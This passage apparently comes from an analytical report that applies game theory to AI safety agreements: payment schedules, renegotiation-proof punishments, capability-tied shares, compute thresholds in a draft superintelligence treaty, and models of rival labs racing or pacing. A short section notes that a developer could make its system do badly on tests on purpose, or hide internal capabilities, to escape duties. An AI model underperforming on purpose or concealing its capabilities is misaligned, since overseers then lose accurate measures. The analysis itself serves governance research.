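Who has to pay first determines whether A and B can rely on each other's payments. Suppose each earns 5 a year from its own customers while the agreement lasts. To reach the repaired schedule, B must pay A 2.4 in year 0 and 1 in year 1, and A must pay B 1 a year from year 2 on. If A withheld its payment in year 2, B would leave, and A would have 5 that year and 3 a year afterwards, worth 17 in total. Paying is worth 20 to A, so A pays.

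B's early payments are more of a problem. If B is due to pay at the end of year 0, it can keep the 2.4 and leave. It then gets 5 plus an outside option of 28 a year later, which together are worth 27.4 today, while complying is worth only 25. B should therefore pay at the start of the year, before A starts holding back. If B refuses, A doesn't cooperate, and B gets only its outside option of 24.4.

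B may not have the money, though. In Thomas and Worrall (2010), *Dynamic Relational Contracts with Credit Constraints*, backloading takes time because early payments are limited. Without those limits, the party that can't commit could pay a large sum at the start, and the agreement could be efficient from the second period on. A young AI company that needs cash for computing power would face such a limit. If B can't survive on less than 4 a year, it must get 4 in year 0 as well as in year 1. Its total at signing then rises to 26.4 and A's falls to 23.6. A still has good reason to sign, so in this case B's need for cash changes the split but doesn't prevent an agreement.

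Impatience can rule out heavy backloading. Thomas and Worrall note that backloading works less well when the party that can't commit cares less about the future than the other party does. B would accept the repaired schedule at any discount factor, because it gives B at least as much every year as B could earn alone. The more heavily backloaded schedule of 1, 4 and 6.5 gives B only 1 in year 0, when B could earn 2 alone. At a discount factor of 0.7 instead of 0.8, B values this schedule at 14.4 and its outside option at 14.6, so it refuses to sign. An agreement with an impatient party is therefore harder to protect against growth beyond what everybody expected.

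The payer might also look for a cheaper partner once the large payments fall due. Ray concedes that if an employer can replace workers at no cost, terms can't improve over time, because the employer would dismiss each worker as soon as the better terms were due. Backloading becomes possible again if hiring and training are expensive, or if future workers can see how the employer treated earlier ones. A has less opportunity to replace its partner, because a rival AI developer dropped from the agreement would keep competing with A and would no longer be bound by any limits.

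B may have new partners available too. In one of Ray's extensions, an agent who reneges can start again with somebody who knows nothing about its past. Backloading discourages this because the agent would have to go back to the poor terms of the initial phase. This protection is weaker for a growing AI company, since a new partner might offer it better terms once it is stronger.

### Reopening the terms every year

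The two parties will never both want to change an efficient schedule, since any change that helped one would hurt the other. But one of them may have become strong enough to insist on a change. Ray acknowledges that his result no longer holds if the parties bargain afresh on every date with the same bargaining power. Nothing else changes over time in his model, so they would agree to the same terms each time.

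If one party is growing, the terms would still change over time. Suppose A and B bargain again each year and split that year's gain from cooperation equally. In year 0, A could earn 3 alone and B could earn 2. Cooperation adds 5, so B gets $2+2.5=4.5$. By the same calculation, B gets 5.5 in year 1 and 6.5 from year 2 on. At signing, the agreement is worth 29.7 to B and 20.3 to A. A single Nash bargain over the whole future gave the same totals, but with yearly bargaining the parties receive their shares at times that keep both of them in the agreement.

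A and B can therefore get a stable schedule without making promises about later years, but A then gets 20.3 instead of 25. To get 25, A needs B to stick to the original schedule in year 1, when B could ask for 5.5 and the schedule gives it only 4. A can best protect itself by collecting as much as possible at the start.

### Punishments the parties would rather cancel

Renegotiation also affects what happens after a violation. Suppose Alder and Birch, while they are still equally strong, each get 5 a year if both hold back and 3 if both race. If only one races, it gets 7 and the other gets 1. The discount factor is 0.8, so holding back forever is worth 25 to each. They agree that any violation will end cooperation permanently. A violator would get 7 once and then 3 a year, worth 19 in total, so the threat seems sufficient to deter violations.

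But after a violation both would face 15, and both could have 25 again if they forgave it. If Birch expects forgiveness, a violation is worth $7+0.8\times 25=27$ to it, and the agreement fails. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that threats of this kind are implausible when carrying them out also hurts the punisher. An agreement is renegotiation-proof if the parties would not jointly prefer to cancel its promised punishments and rewards when they fall due. Farrell and Maskin define a weaker version, which requires only that no situation the agreement can lead to is better for both parties than another such situation. They find that in many games this requirement limits how much cooperation is possible.

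Alder and Birch can meet the requirement by choosing a punishment that benefits the victim. If Birch violates the agreement, Alder races for one year while Birch holds back, and then both return to cooperating. Alder gets $7+0.8\times 25=27$, more than the 25 from cooperating right away, so it has no reason to forgive. Birch gets $1+0.8\times 25=21$. It accepts this because refusing would bring it 3 that year and the same punishment a year later, for a total of $3+0.8\times 21=19.8$. With this punishment, a violation is worth $7+0.8\times 21=23.8$ to Birch, still less than the 25 from cooperating. The agreement holds, but the loss from violating it has shrunk from 6 to 1.2.

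Patient parties lose less from this restriction. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) shows that in almost all two-player games with finitely many actions, sufficiently patient players can reach an efficient outcome that is renegotiation-proof in the weaker sense. *A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Guenther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2018) corrects a mistake in one of Farrell and Maskin's original proofs by making the conditions slightly stricter.

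In *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining*, Miller and Watson (2013) model parties who can bargain in every period. Good cooperation under an agreement generally requires the parties to act in ways that are bad for both of them when talks fail. An earlier draft, *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, gives the example of strikes and lockouts, which destroy value while they last. In the theory, these never happen because the parties always reach a deal, but they still determine what each party gets.

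If we apply this to Alder and Birch, the disagreement outcome becomes the year in which only Alder races. That year would give Alder 27 and Birch 21, a total of 48, while cooperating would give them a total of 50. They agree to skip the race and split the 2 they save equally, so Alder gets 28 and Birch gets 22. A violation is then worth $7+0.8\times 22=24.6$ to Birch, so complying is still better for Birch, but only by 0.4.

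A little growth would eliminate this small margin. If racing alone came to be worth 7.5 to Birch instead of 7, a violation would be worth 25.1, and Birch would violate the agreement. The threat to end cooperation permanently would reduce that value to 19.5, which would be low enough to deter Birch, but nobody would believe the threat. Alder and Birch would need a longer punishment, such as two or three years in which only Alder races. If the punishment lasted four years, Birch would do better to race than to accept it.

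A year of racing on AI may also increase the risk of a disaster that would harm both firms, which gives Alder another reason to call it off. Alder would be more willing to enforce a penalty that transfers benefits from one firm to the other. If Birch gives Alder 4 and both keep holding back, Birch ends up with 21, the same as under the year of punishment, while Alder gets 29 instead of 27.

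## How can a safety specification change with capability without weakening?

A keeps B in the agreement by giving B a larger share as B grows, which works only if A has something to give. Suppose Alder and Birch have agreed only on the risk limit for their DNA-design systems. Once Alder has pulled ahead, the only concession Birch can make to keep Alder in the agreement is a looser limit. The agreement then lasts only because its limit is loosened while the systems it covers become more dangerous.

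Loosening is also an inefficient way to keep a party in. From year 2, B could get 30 by leaving, a figure we assume already allows for any danger its departure would create. The equal split gives B 5 a year. Suppose each step of loosening earns B another 1 a year but adds 3 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster that ends everyone's benefits. If loosening were harmless, one step would be enough, since 6 a year is worth 30. With the added risk, it is worth only $6/(1-0.8\times 0.97)=26.8$. Keeping B takes four steps, which make its 9 a year worth 30.4. The yearly chance of disaster is then 12%, and A's 5 a year is worth 16.9 instead of 25. If A instead paid B 1 a year, B would stay, A's remaining 4 a year would be worth 20, and the risk wouldn't change.

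Most of the danger may also come late. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs racing from systems that automate machine-learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. Gan assumes, for illustration, that three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. A specification that loosened with capability would be weakest in those months.

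### A fixed core and terms that move

The parties can avoid this by dividing the specification in two. The core requirements are the part that nobody may trade away, however strong a party becomes. The other terms can change, including each party's duties, its share of the benefits, its votes and its access to shared resources. If $c$ is a system's measured capability and $s$ describes the safeguards around it, a core requirement has the form

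$$R(c,s)\ \le\ \bar R\qquad\text{for every } c ,$$

where $R$ is the probability of a particular harm and $\bar R$ is a limit that stays the same. A more capable system usually carries more risk under the same safeguards, so its developer must add safeguards to stay below the limit. The adjustable terms are separate functions of $c$. For Alder and Birch, the limit on pathogen risk would belong to the core. How often inspectors visit and how the firms divide revenue would be adjustable.

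Nobody can yet calculate $R$ reliably for a frontier system, so a real agreement needs something measurable in its place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the amount of computation in a training run. The treaty would stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until they can do so safely. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above $10^{22}$. Members would also have to put every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s under monitoring.

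Under a fixed limit on computation, risk grows as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of $10^{24}$ operations two years after signing would produce what $9\times 10^{24}$ would have produced at signing. To keep capability where it was, the parties would by then have to lower the ban's threshold to about $1.1\times 10^{23}$ operations. They would also have to shrink the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, alone was worth about two years of average progress. The draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms.

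The draft's voting rules protect these limits better from deliberate loosening than from gradual weakening as algorithms improve. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, decides by consensus, and each member can veto changes by the treaty's technical body. In an emergency, the head of that body can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. A fast-growing country can therefore block a permanent tightening and wait for better algorithms to weaken the existing limit. The parties could prevent this by having the threshold fall automatically each year at the measured rate of algorithmic progress, unless both countries agree to hold it steady.

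### A clause tied to measured capability

The shares of A and B can follow capability too. Under the repaired schedule, B gets 2.6, then 4, then 6 a year, on dates fixed at signing. Suppose tests let the parties estimate $c_t$, the amount B could earn alone in year $t$. They could agree that B's share will start at 2.2 and then be

$$w_t=\min\{\,7,\ \max(w_{t-1},\ c_t+0.1)\,\}.$$

B's share rises when B could otherwise do better alone, with a margin of 0.1, and it never falls. It stops rising at 7 because A could get 3 by leaving. If B grows as expected, it gets 2.2, then 4.1, then 6.1 a year. This arrangement is worth 25 to B at signing, the same as the repaired schedule, but the two differ if B grows faster or slower than expected.

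| What B could earn alone | Schedule with fixed dates | Clause tied to capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, then 6 a year, as expected | B gets 2.6, 4, then 6 and stays | B gets 2.2, 4.1, then 6.1 and stays |
| 2, then 4 a year | B gets 2.6, 4, then 6 and stays | B gets 2.2, then 4.1 and stays |
| 2, then 6 a year | B leaves in year 1 | B gets 2.2, then 6.1 and stays |

If B's growth stalls, A loses 1.9 more a year under the fixed schedule than under the clause, starting in year 2. If B grows a year early, it leaves in year 1, because leaving is worth 30 to it and staying under the fixed schedule is worth only 28.

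The clause depends on accurate tests. If they estimate B's earnings at 5.5 when the true figure is 6, the clause pays 5.6 and B leaves. Raising the margin from 0.1 to 0.5 would just cover that error, but A would then pay 0.4 more every year, including the years when the tests are right.

Duties should become stricter as B grows, and A has to compensate B for the stricter duties as well. If inspections cost B 0.3 a year once B could earn 6 alone, B's share must rise from 6.1 to 6.4 to keep B equally willing to stay. A would keep 3.6, which is still more than 3.

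The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has proposed a duty of this kind for companies that automate AI research. If a company crosses a threshold at which the automation poses severe risks, policy would encourage it to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers, developing applications, making the automation safer or making society more resilient. The company could recover some of the duty's cost by serving customers.

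A requirement to devote more computing power to safety may also need a limit on capability research. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that three racing labs devote to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. But the labs also raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers. Serving customers earns the labs nothing in the model, so they can easily shift that computing power to research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives those services a value, and finds that who should give up computing power for safety depends partly on how much of the freed power could serve customers. The model doesn't cover who bears the financial cost, so the parties would have to bargain over that.

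### Measuring capability and gaming the measure

B may want to hide its growth to avoid new duties, or exaggerate it to get a larger share. Performance tests make exaggeration harder, because a developer can't easily make its system score above its ability unless it has trained the system on the test questions. A developer can still make its system do badly on purpose, but a share that rises with demonstrated capability gives B a reason to show what it can do. Under the clause, B would lose 2 a year by hiding its growth from 4 to 6. It may still hide a breakthrough if the secret lead is worth more than that.

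Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do before training it, so their draft sets thresholds on computation instead. Before a training run above $10^{22}$ operations, the developer must submit its code, data and an estimate of the total computation, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run on site. The technical body can then test the trained model to learn how capable a model a given amount of computation now produces, and use the results to revise the thresholds.

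The draft is also meant to close the obvious loopholes in the count. Developers might use low-precision arithmetic to make a run look smaller, so the count is the higher of the total number of operations and the equivalent number of standard 16-bit operations. They might continue training an old model, so a separate limit of $10^{23}$ operations applies to further training. They might also use small clusters that nobody monitors. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach $10^{22}$ operations but two years to reach $10^{24}$.

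A count of training misses some gains in capability. For example, better prompting can make an old model much more capable, so the technical body would have to keep testing models already in use. Finke considers limits defined by capability instead, such as a ban on systems that can copy themselves without help. These would follow the danger more closely, but nobody has yet defined levels of capability in a way that holds up when developers try to get around them.

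### What can the others offer a growing party?

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) describes three things AI leaders could share: resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. Much of the work on benefit sharing concerns countries that are behind. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), for example, worry in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that current development will exclude billions of people from AI's benefits. A party that is pulling ahead is harder to please because it already has much of what the others could offer.

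The value of an offer also depends on how much of it the recipient could keep after leaving. From year 2, the equal split leaves B 1 a year short of what it could earn alone. Suppose A gives B something worth $x$ a year, at a cost to A of the same amount, and B would keep a fraction $k$ of that value outside the agreement. B stays if

$$5+x\ \ge\ 6+kx,\qquad\text{or}\qquad x\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-k}.$$

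If B would keep nothing, A has to give 1 a year. If B would keep half, A has to give 2, which leaves A with 3, no more than it could get by leaving. If B would keep more than half, A would do better to leave than to hold B this way.

| Benefit | Who pays | Can the others withhold it after exit? | Does it add to the recipient's capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised computing power | Members that supply or host the chips | Yes, if they control the chips | Yes, unless supervision limits its use |
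| Shared safety research | Members that fund it | Not once it is public | Sometimes |
| Revenue share | The other members | Yes, but only future payments | Indirectly, if the recipient spends it on development |
| Market access | Competing firms in the importing country | Yes, if the importer can do without the product | Indirectly, through revenue |
| Voting weight | Members whose influence shrinks | Yes | No |

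The draft treaty would let members own and use AI chips under supervision, but they would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders. MIRI also suggests giving members access to the coalition's own clusters for beneficial uses. Richer members would help poorer ones with their costs, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund does for countries phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment during that time.

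On paper, then, $k$ is close to zero. But a powerful country with the chips on its own territory might refuse. Scher and colleagues mention stronger arrangements, such as switches that let the United States and China shut off each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing the licences. They are more cautious about chip-making equipment than about chips, because chips last only a few years, while a country could join, build its own supply chain with the equipment and then withdraw. Transfers of equipment therefore need the Council's consensus.

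Published safety research gives B little reason to stay in the agreement, because nobody can take it back. The other parties should often share it anyway, since a party that left without it would be more dangerous to everyone. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international safety project that would publish its safety findings but license commercially valuable inventions to member states at affordable prices. Only the licences would give members much reason to stay.

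Some safety work gives a competitor hardly any advantage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* compares it to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Other joint work could advance a rival's capabilities or reveal sensitive information, two of the risks that *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines.

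**Revenue shares.** Payments stop when B leaves, and sharing revenue can also make racing less attractive. In Gan's model, labs compete for a prize for commercial leadership, and finishing sooner improves a lab's chance of winning. If speed didn't affect who won, three labs would cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to 0.33%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. Gan doesn't model revenue sharing, but labs that agreed to split the prize equally, whoever won, would have the same incentives. Splitting only half the prize equally would be like making the contest half as decisive, which in the model leaves a 49% probability of catastrophe.

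If a lab's share rises with its capability, labs regain some of the incentive to race. The parties could limit this by raising shares only up to the capability level that the core requirements allow. They would also need to audit one another's revenue, and American labs would probably need an antitrust exemption.

MIRI proposes that members ban imports of AI services from non-members. Otherwise, firms in non-member countries might undercut members' firms by skipping safety checks. Most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both, so the threat of a ban could keep them in the agreement. It would do much less to keep the United States or China in. And as a country's AI systems improve, banning them would hurt customers in member countries more, so the threat becomes less believable.

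*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) warns that the United States and China could withhold their best AI systems from states that have come to rely on them. They could use the same threat to keep those states in an agreement, but it would not work on a country that builds the best systems itself.

**Voting weight.** B loses its extra votes if it leaves, and they give it no new capability. But if votes followed the shares in the clause, B would hold 61% of the votes in year 2, up from 22%, and 70% if its share reached the maximum. B could then rewrite the specification alone under a simple-majority rule, and at 70% even under a two-thirds rule. B's extra votes should therefore count only on some of the adjustable terms, and not on its own share. Changes to the core should need everyone's consent.

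Governments may refuse to offer the benefits that would work best. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* outlines Plan A, Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal for a verified deal between the United States and China. Frontier data centres would publish their training methods, and companies in several countries could reach similar levels of capability. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that these concessions would attract China but are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping export controls and access to American models out of the talks, which would rule out two of the strongest incentives.

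Plan A also leaves open how the countries would settle such questions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises it for explaining in detail how each side could see and destroy the other's computing power, but not how the two would make decisions together.

### Fixing the terms once or bargaining every year

A schedule or a clause limits what B can ask for later. The table compares both with the yearly bargaining described earlier, which also keeps every party in the agreement but gives B more.

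| | B gets in year 0, year 1 and later years | B's total at signing | A's total at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, which B leaves in year 2 | 5, 5, 6 | 28.2 | 18.6 |
| Schedule fixed at signing | 2.6, 4, 6 | 25 | 25 |
| Clause tied to capability | 2.2, 4.1, 6.1 | 25 | 25 |
| Yearly bargaining | 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 29.7 | 20.3 |

If B didn't grow, yearly bargaining would give it 4.5 a year, or 22.5 in total, and A would get 27.5. Growth therefore raises B's total by 7.2 and lowers A's by the same amount, even though it adds nothing to the 50 they share.

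Yearly bargaining also gives both parties a reason to spend money improving their outside options. If a project costs 1 today and raises what a party could earn alone by 0.6 a year from next year on, that party's share rises by 0.3 a year, which is worth 1.2 today. But if both parties do this, their shares don't change and each has spent 1 for nothing. The yearly gain from cooperating also falls by 1.2, so the agreement can absorb less growth in future.

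Tying B's share to its capability doesn't remove this temptation. Once B is close to leaving, its share under the clause rises by the full 0.6, so the project is worth 2.4 to B instead of 1.2. The parties could reduce the temptation by making limits on computing power or chip-making equipment part of the core.

A gives up less in yearly bargaining if the parties change what happens when talks fail. B's 29.7 depends on cooperation stopping for the year if there is no deal. If last year's terms continue instead, B can get more only by threatening to leave, and A can ignore the threat unless B would gain by leaving. If B starts at 2.6, A has to offer only 4 in year 1 and 6 from year 2 on, as in the repaired schedule. Amendments to the draft treaty work this way, because the existing text stays in force until the Council agrees to change it.

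Regular talks are still useful for unforeseen changes, which no formula covers. The draft provides for a review conference every three years, though Scher and colleagues think AI may move too fast for that. A and B could let the clause handle ordinary growth and hold talks when something unexpected happens. The core and the latest terms would stay in force in the meantime.

### When can the parties relax the limits?

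Relaxing a capability limit doesn't have to weaken the specification. If better safeguards reduce the risk at a given level of capability, the parties can allow more capable systems and keep $\bar R$ unchanged. They need to distinguish this from relaxing the limit in response to a strong party's threat to leave.

Finke calls a condition for raising the limit on computation a "relaxation condition". The arms-control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey mainly cover how a single member can leave, and none specifies what would have to happen for the whole treaty to end. Finke rates several possible relaxation conditions, giving the most weight to how accurately they reflect the danger, then to how much sovereignty they preserve. Finke also considers how easily the parties can verify the conditions and how well they have worked before.

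| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No AI-related incidents have occurred | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Preparedness has improved | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Extraordinary events justify one member's withdrawal | Low | Low | High | Medium |

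Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with more powerful AI. Finke rates it highest for accuracy, but measuring it is an open problem. In one trial Finke describes, testers with strong incentives spent 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the challenge opened to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that accepted the earlier result as proof of safety would have relaxed its limits too soon.

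Companies that stood to profit would also work to meet whatever condition the treaty set for relaxing its limits, whether or not the danger had passed. Opponents could try to keep the condition from being met, for instance by deliberately causing AI incidents. If the condition were a global project that had to include a certain country, that country could keep the limits in force by refusing to join.

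Scher and colleagues suggest combining several conditions: a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. They accept that this could take decades. A party that expects to gain from faster development may be unwilling to wait that long.

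Finke's own recommendation has a much shorter timetable. The restrictions would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. The agreement would probably end if the talks failed, so whichever party had grown most by then would have the strongest bargaining position. In the case of A and B, B could ask for 6.5 a year instead of 6. Developers who expected the limits to expire could also prepare to expand as soon as the limits ended.

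Keeping the limits until everyone agrees to relax them would avoid this, but Finke warns that a country with no acceptable way out is more likely to violate the agreement. Finke therefore allows withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a shorter period than in most of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. The superintelligence treaty would require a departing country to give 12 months' notice and surrender chips. That would make leaving much less attractive, but a government that isn't sure it will want to stay may refuse to sign on those terms.

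## When will rival AI companies hold back without outside enforcement?

A growing party may stay in an agreement without being paid if leaving would risk a disaster, as B did when the yearly risk was 5%. Rival AI companies could have the same reason to hold back. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but added that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which followed two months later, they work out when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without government help.

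### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Firm $i$'s capability, $A_i$, is the total of its past speeds, so a firm gains one unit of capability in a year at full speed. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate $g$ between 0 and 1. The threshold stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, and neither firm can affect it.

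There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, meaning the yearly rate at which disaster strikes, depends on how far that firm is above the threshold and never falls as the distance grows. The other firm's capability has no effect on it. Even during a pause, existing systems stay dangerous until the threshold rises to their level.

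Until a disaster, firm $i$ earns profit at the rate

$$\exp(\alpha A_i-\beta A_j),\qquad \alpha>\beta>0 .$$

A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. Suppose the strengths of these two effects are $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=0.1$, and the threshold moves at half the speed of a racing firm ($g=0.5$). If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at $\alpha-\beta=0.2$, or 20% a year, but the danger grows too. If both start at the threshold and keep pace with it, each firm's profit grows at 10% a year with no danger.

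### Comparing joint pacing with joint racing

Let $r$ be the discount rate, the continuous-time counterpart of the discount factor. At $r=0.3$, a benefit a year from now counts for about 74% of the same benefit today. For two firms that start level on the threshold with profits of 1 a year, pacing together forever is worth

$$P=\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,e^{g(\alpha-\beta)t}\,dt=\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)} .$$

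Racing together brings faster growth, but each year's profit counts only if no disaster has happened yet. With a constant hazard $\lambda$, racing forever is worth

$$R=\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,e^{(\alpha-\beta)t}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,dt=\frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda} .$$

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which means

$$\lambda\ \ge\ (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

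The right side is the extra profit growth both firms get by racing. In the example, it is $0.5\times 0.2=0.1$ a year, which is equivalent to a yearly chance of disaster of about 9.5%.

In the full model, the hazard can rise as racing firms move further above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the effective hazard as the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual hazard. The examples below assume the hazard is constant above the threshold, so the effective hazard equals the actual one.

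### Why a shared preference isn't enough

Even when pacing together is worth more to each firm than racing together, pacing may not last, because each firm controls only its own speed. At a hazard of 0.12, pacing together is worth 5 to each firm and racing together is worth 4.5. But if Birch kept pacing whatever Alder did, Alder could race alone, and its profit would grow at $\alpha-g\beta=0.25$ a year. Racing alone would be worth $1/(0.3-0.25+0.12)=5.9$ to Alder, so it would race.

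Pacing can therefore be an equilibrium only if Birch responds. Fudenberg and Koh examine two pairs of strategies, racing and pacing. Under racing, both firms always develop at full speed. Under pacing, firms that are level with each other move along with the threshold if they are on it, and pause until it reaches them if they are a little above it. A firm that falls behind races until it catches up. Knowing this, the leading firm chooses how far above the threshold to race, then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. A leader already on the threshold may move along with it while its rival closes the gap.

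Under these strategies, Birch starts racing as soon as Alder does, so Alder never builds a lead. Alder gets 4.5 from racing instead of 5.9 and prefers to keep pacing. The lowest hazard at which pacing is an equilibrium is therefore still 0.1.

A separate cutoff determines when racing is a company's best response to a rival that races. Suppose Alder leads, is at the threshold, and expects Birch to race whatever happens. If Alder slows to the threshold's pace, it gives up profit growth of $(1-g)\alpha=0.15$ a year and avoids the hazard. Alder therefore does better to slow down for a while if the hazard is above 0.15, even though Birch won't slow down in return. If the hazard is lower, both companies do better to race.

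| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Below 0.10 | Racing, and the firms cannot pace together permanently |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.10 to 0.15 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Above 0.15 | Pacing, but not racing |

The remarks at Davos fit the middle range, where each firm would slow down if it expected the other to do so. An agreement in that range only has to convince each firm that the other will slow down, and will respond if it doesn't do the same. It doesn't need to transfer anything between them.

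These are equilibria in plans that depend only on current capabilities and the threshold. A harsher threat, such as racing forever after any violation, doesn't make pacing possible at lower hazards. A firm that races from the threshold gets at least $R$ whatever its rival does, so no threat can make it pace permanently when pacing is worth less than $R$. At low hazards, racing is the only possible outcome if the firms are also impatient enough. With $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=0.1$, the discount rate and hazard must add up to more than 0.5 for this to happen.

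Threats and promises can also make cooperation more dangerous, because the most profitable arrangement isn't always the safest. In part of the middle range, sufficiently patient firms can earn more by taking turns than by pacing, with one developing above the threshold while the other waits. Both firms keep to this arrangement because breaking it would start a race, but it exposes them to a disaster that pacing would avoid.

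Fudenberg and Koh also put a ceiling on the probability of disaster by any given date, whichever equilibrium the firms are in. It applies when $r>\alpha$, $g>1/2$ and the firms start level on the threshold. A firm can always pause, and its rival then has its own reasons to avoid a disaster, which protects the firm that paused. This guarantees each firm a minimum value, $\underline V$. The more danger the firms run, the less they can earn in total, and beyond some cumulative exposure $\bar\Lambda(t)$ there wouldn't be enough for both to get their minimum. Hence

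$$\Pr(\text{disaster by } t)\ \le\ 1-e^{-\bar\Lambda(t)} .$$

How much the ceiling rules out depends on what pausing guarantees a firm. If pausing guarantees no more than racing would, $\bar\Lambda(t)$ is the exposure from racing at full speed, and the formula rules nothing out.

### What a firm does once it is ahead

Under pacing, a firm that has pulled ahead may give its lead away. Suppose Alder is on the threshold with a lead of $G$, counted in years of full-speed work, and the hazard is 0.12. If Alder moves at the threshold's pace while Birch races, Birch catches up after $2G$ years and the two then pace together. Relative to Alder's current profit, this is worth

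$$4+e^{-G/2},$$

while racing forever is worth 4.5. Alder slows down if its lead is shorter than about 1.2 years. Birch pays it nothing and offers no better terms later. Alder holds back because it would lose its own profits in a disaster and because slowing down leads to a future in which neither firm races.

In the middle range, fear of a disaster does less to restrain a firm that is far ahead. With a two-year lead, Alder would get only 4.4 by letting Birch catch up, so it races. Above the upper cutoff of 0.15, a leader on the threshold slows down no matter how long its lead is.

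Whether rivals pause also depends on how far the leading systems are already ahead of safety work. With a hazard of 0.12, two equally capable firms above the threshold will pause only if safety work can catch up within about five and a half months. If it would take longer, they race forever, because pausing means losing months of growth while the danger continues. With a hazard of 0.2, they would wait up to about 19 months. The same two firms could therefore keep to a pacing agreement made early but refuse one offered a year later.

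### Hidden internal capabilities

Birch can respond only to what it sees. To allow for hidden internal models, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag of $L$ years between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals can't observe the capability until then, and it creates neither profit nor danger. Alder can now race for $L$ years before Birch notices, which gives it a lasting lead of $(1-g)L$. If Birch then races forever, cheating is worth

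$$B(L)=\int_0^L e^{-(r-\alpha+g\beta+\lambda)s}\,ds+e^{(1-g)\beta L}\int_L^\infty e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta+\lambda)s}\,ds .$$

The integral from 0 to $L$ covers the capabilities that Alder develops while Birch is still pacing, and the rest covers those it develops once both are racing. With no lag, $B$ is 4.5, which is what Alder gets from joint racing. As the lag grows, $B$ approaches 5.9, which is what Alder would get if Birch never responded. Pacing continues as long as $B(L)$ is at most 5.

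| Effective hazard | Longest lead that a firm on the threshold gives up | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 0.12 | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 0.14 | 3.6 years | 7.5 years |
| Above 0.15 | Any | Any |

These figures depend heavily on the invented growth rates, but the pattern does not. Near the lower cutoff, even a short period of secrecy destroys pacing. In this version, joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, even at high hazards. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an evaluation group such as METR track it from inside.

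The version with a lag leaves out any danger from the hidden systems themselves. A firm might use an internal model to write code or do research, and that model could cause harm long before release. A cheater would then face some of the danger sooner, but so would a rival that did not know it was in a race.

### Do the firms see the danger, and trust each other to see it?

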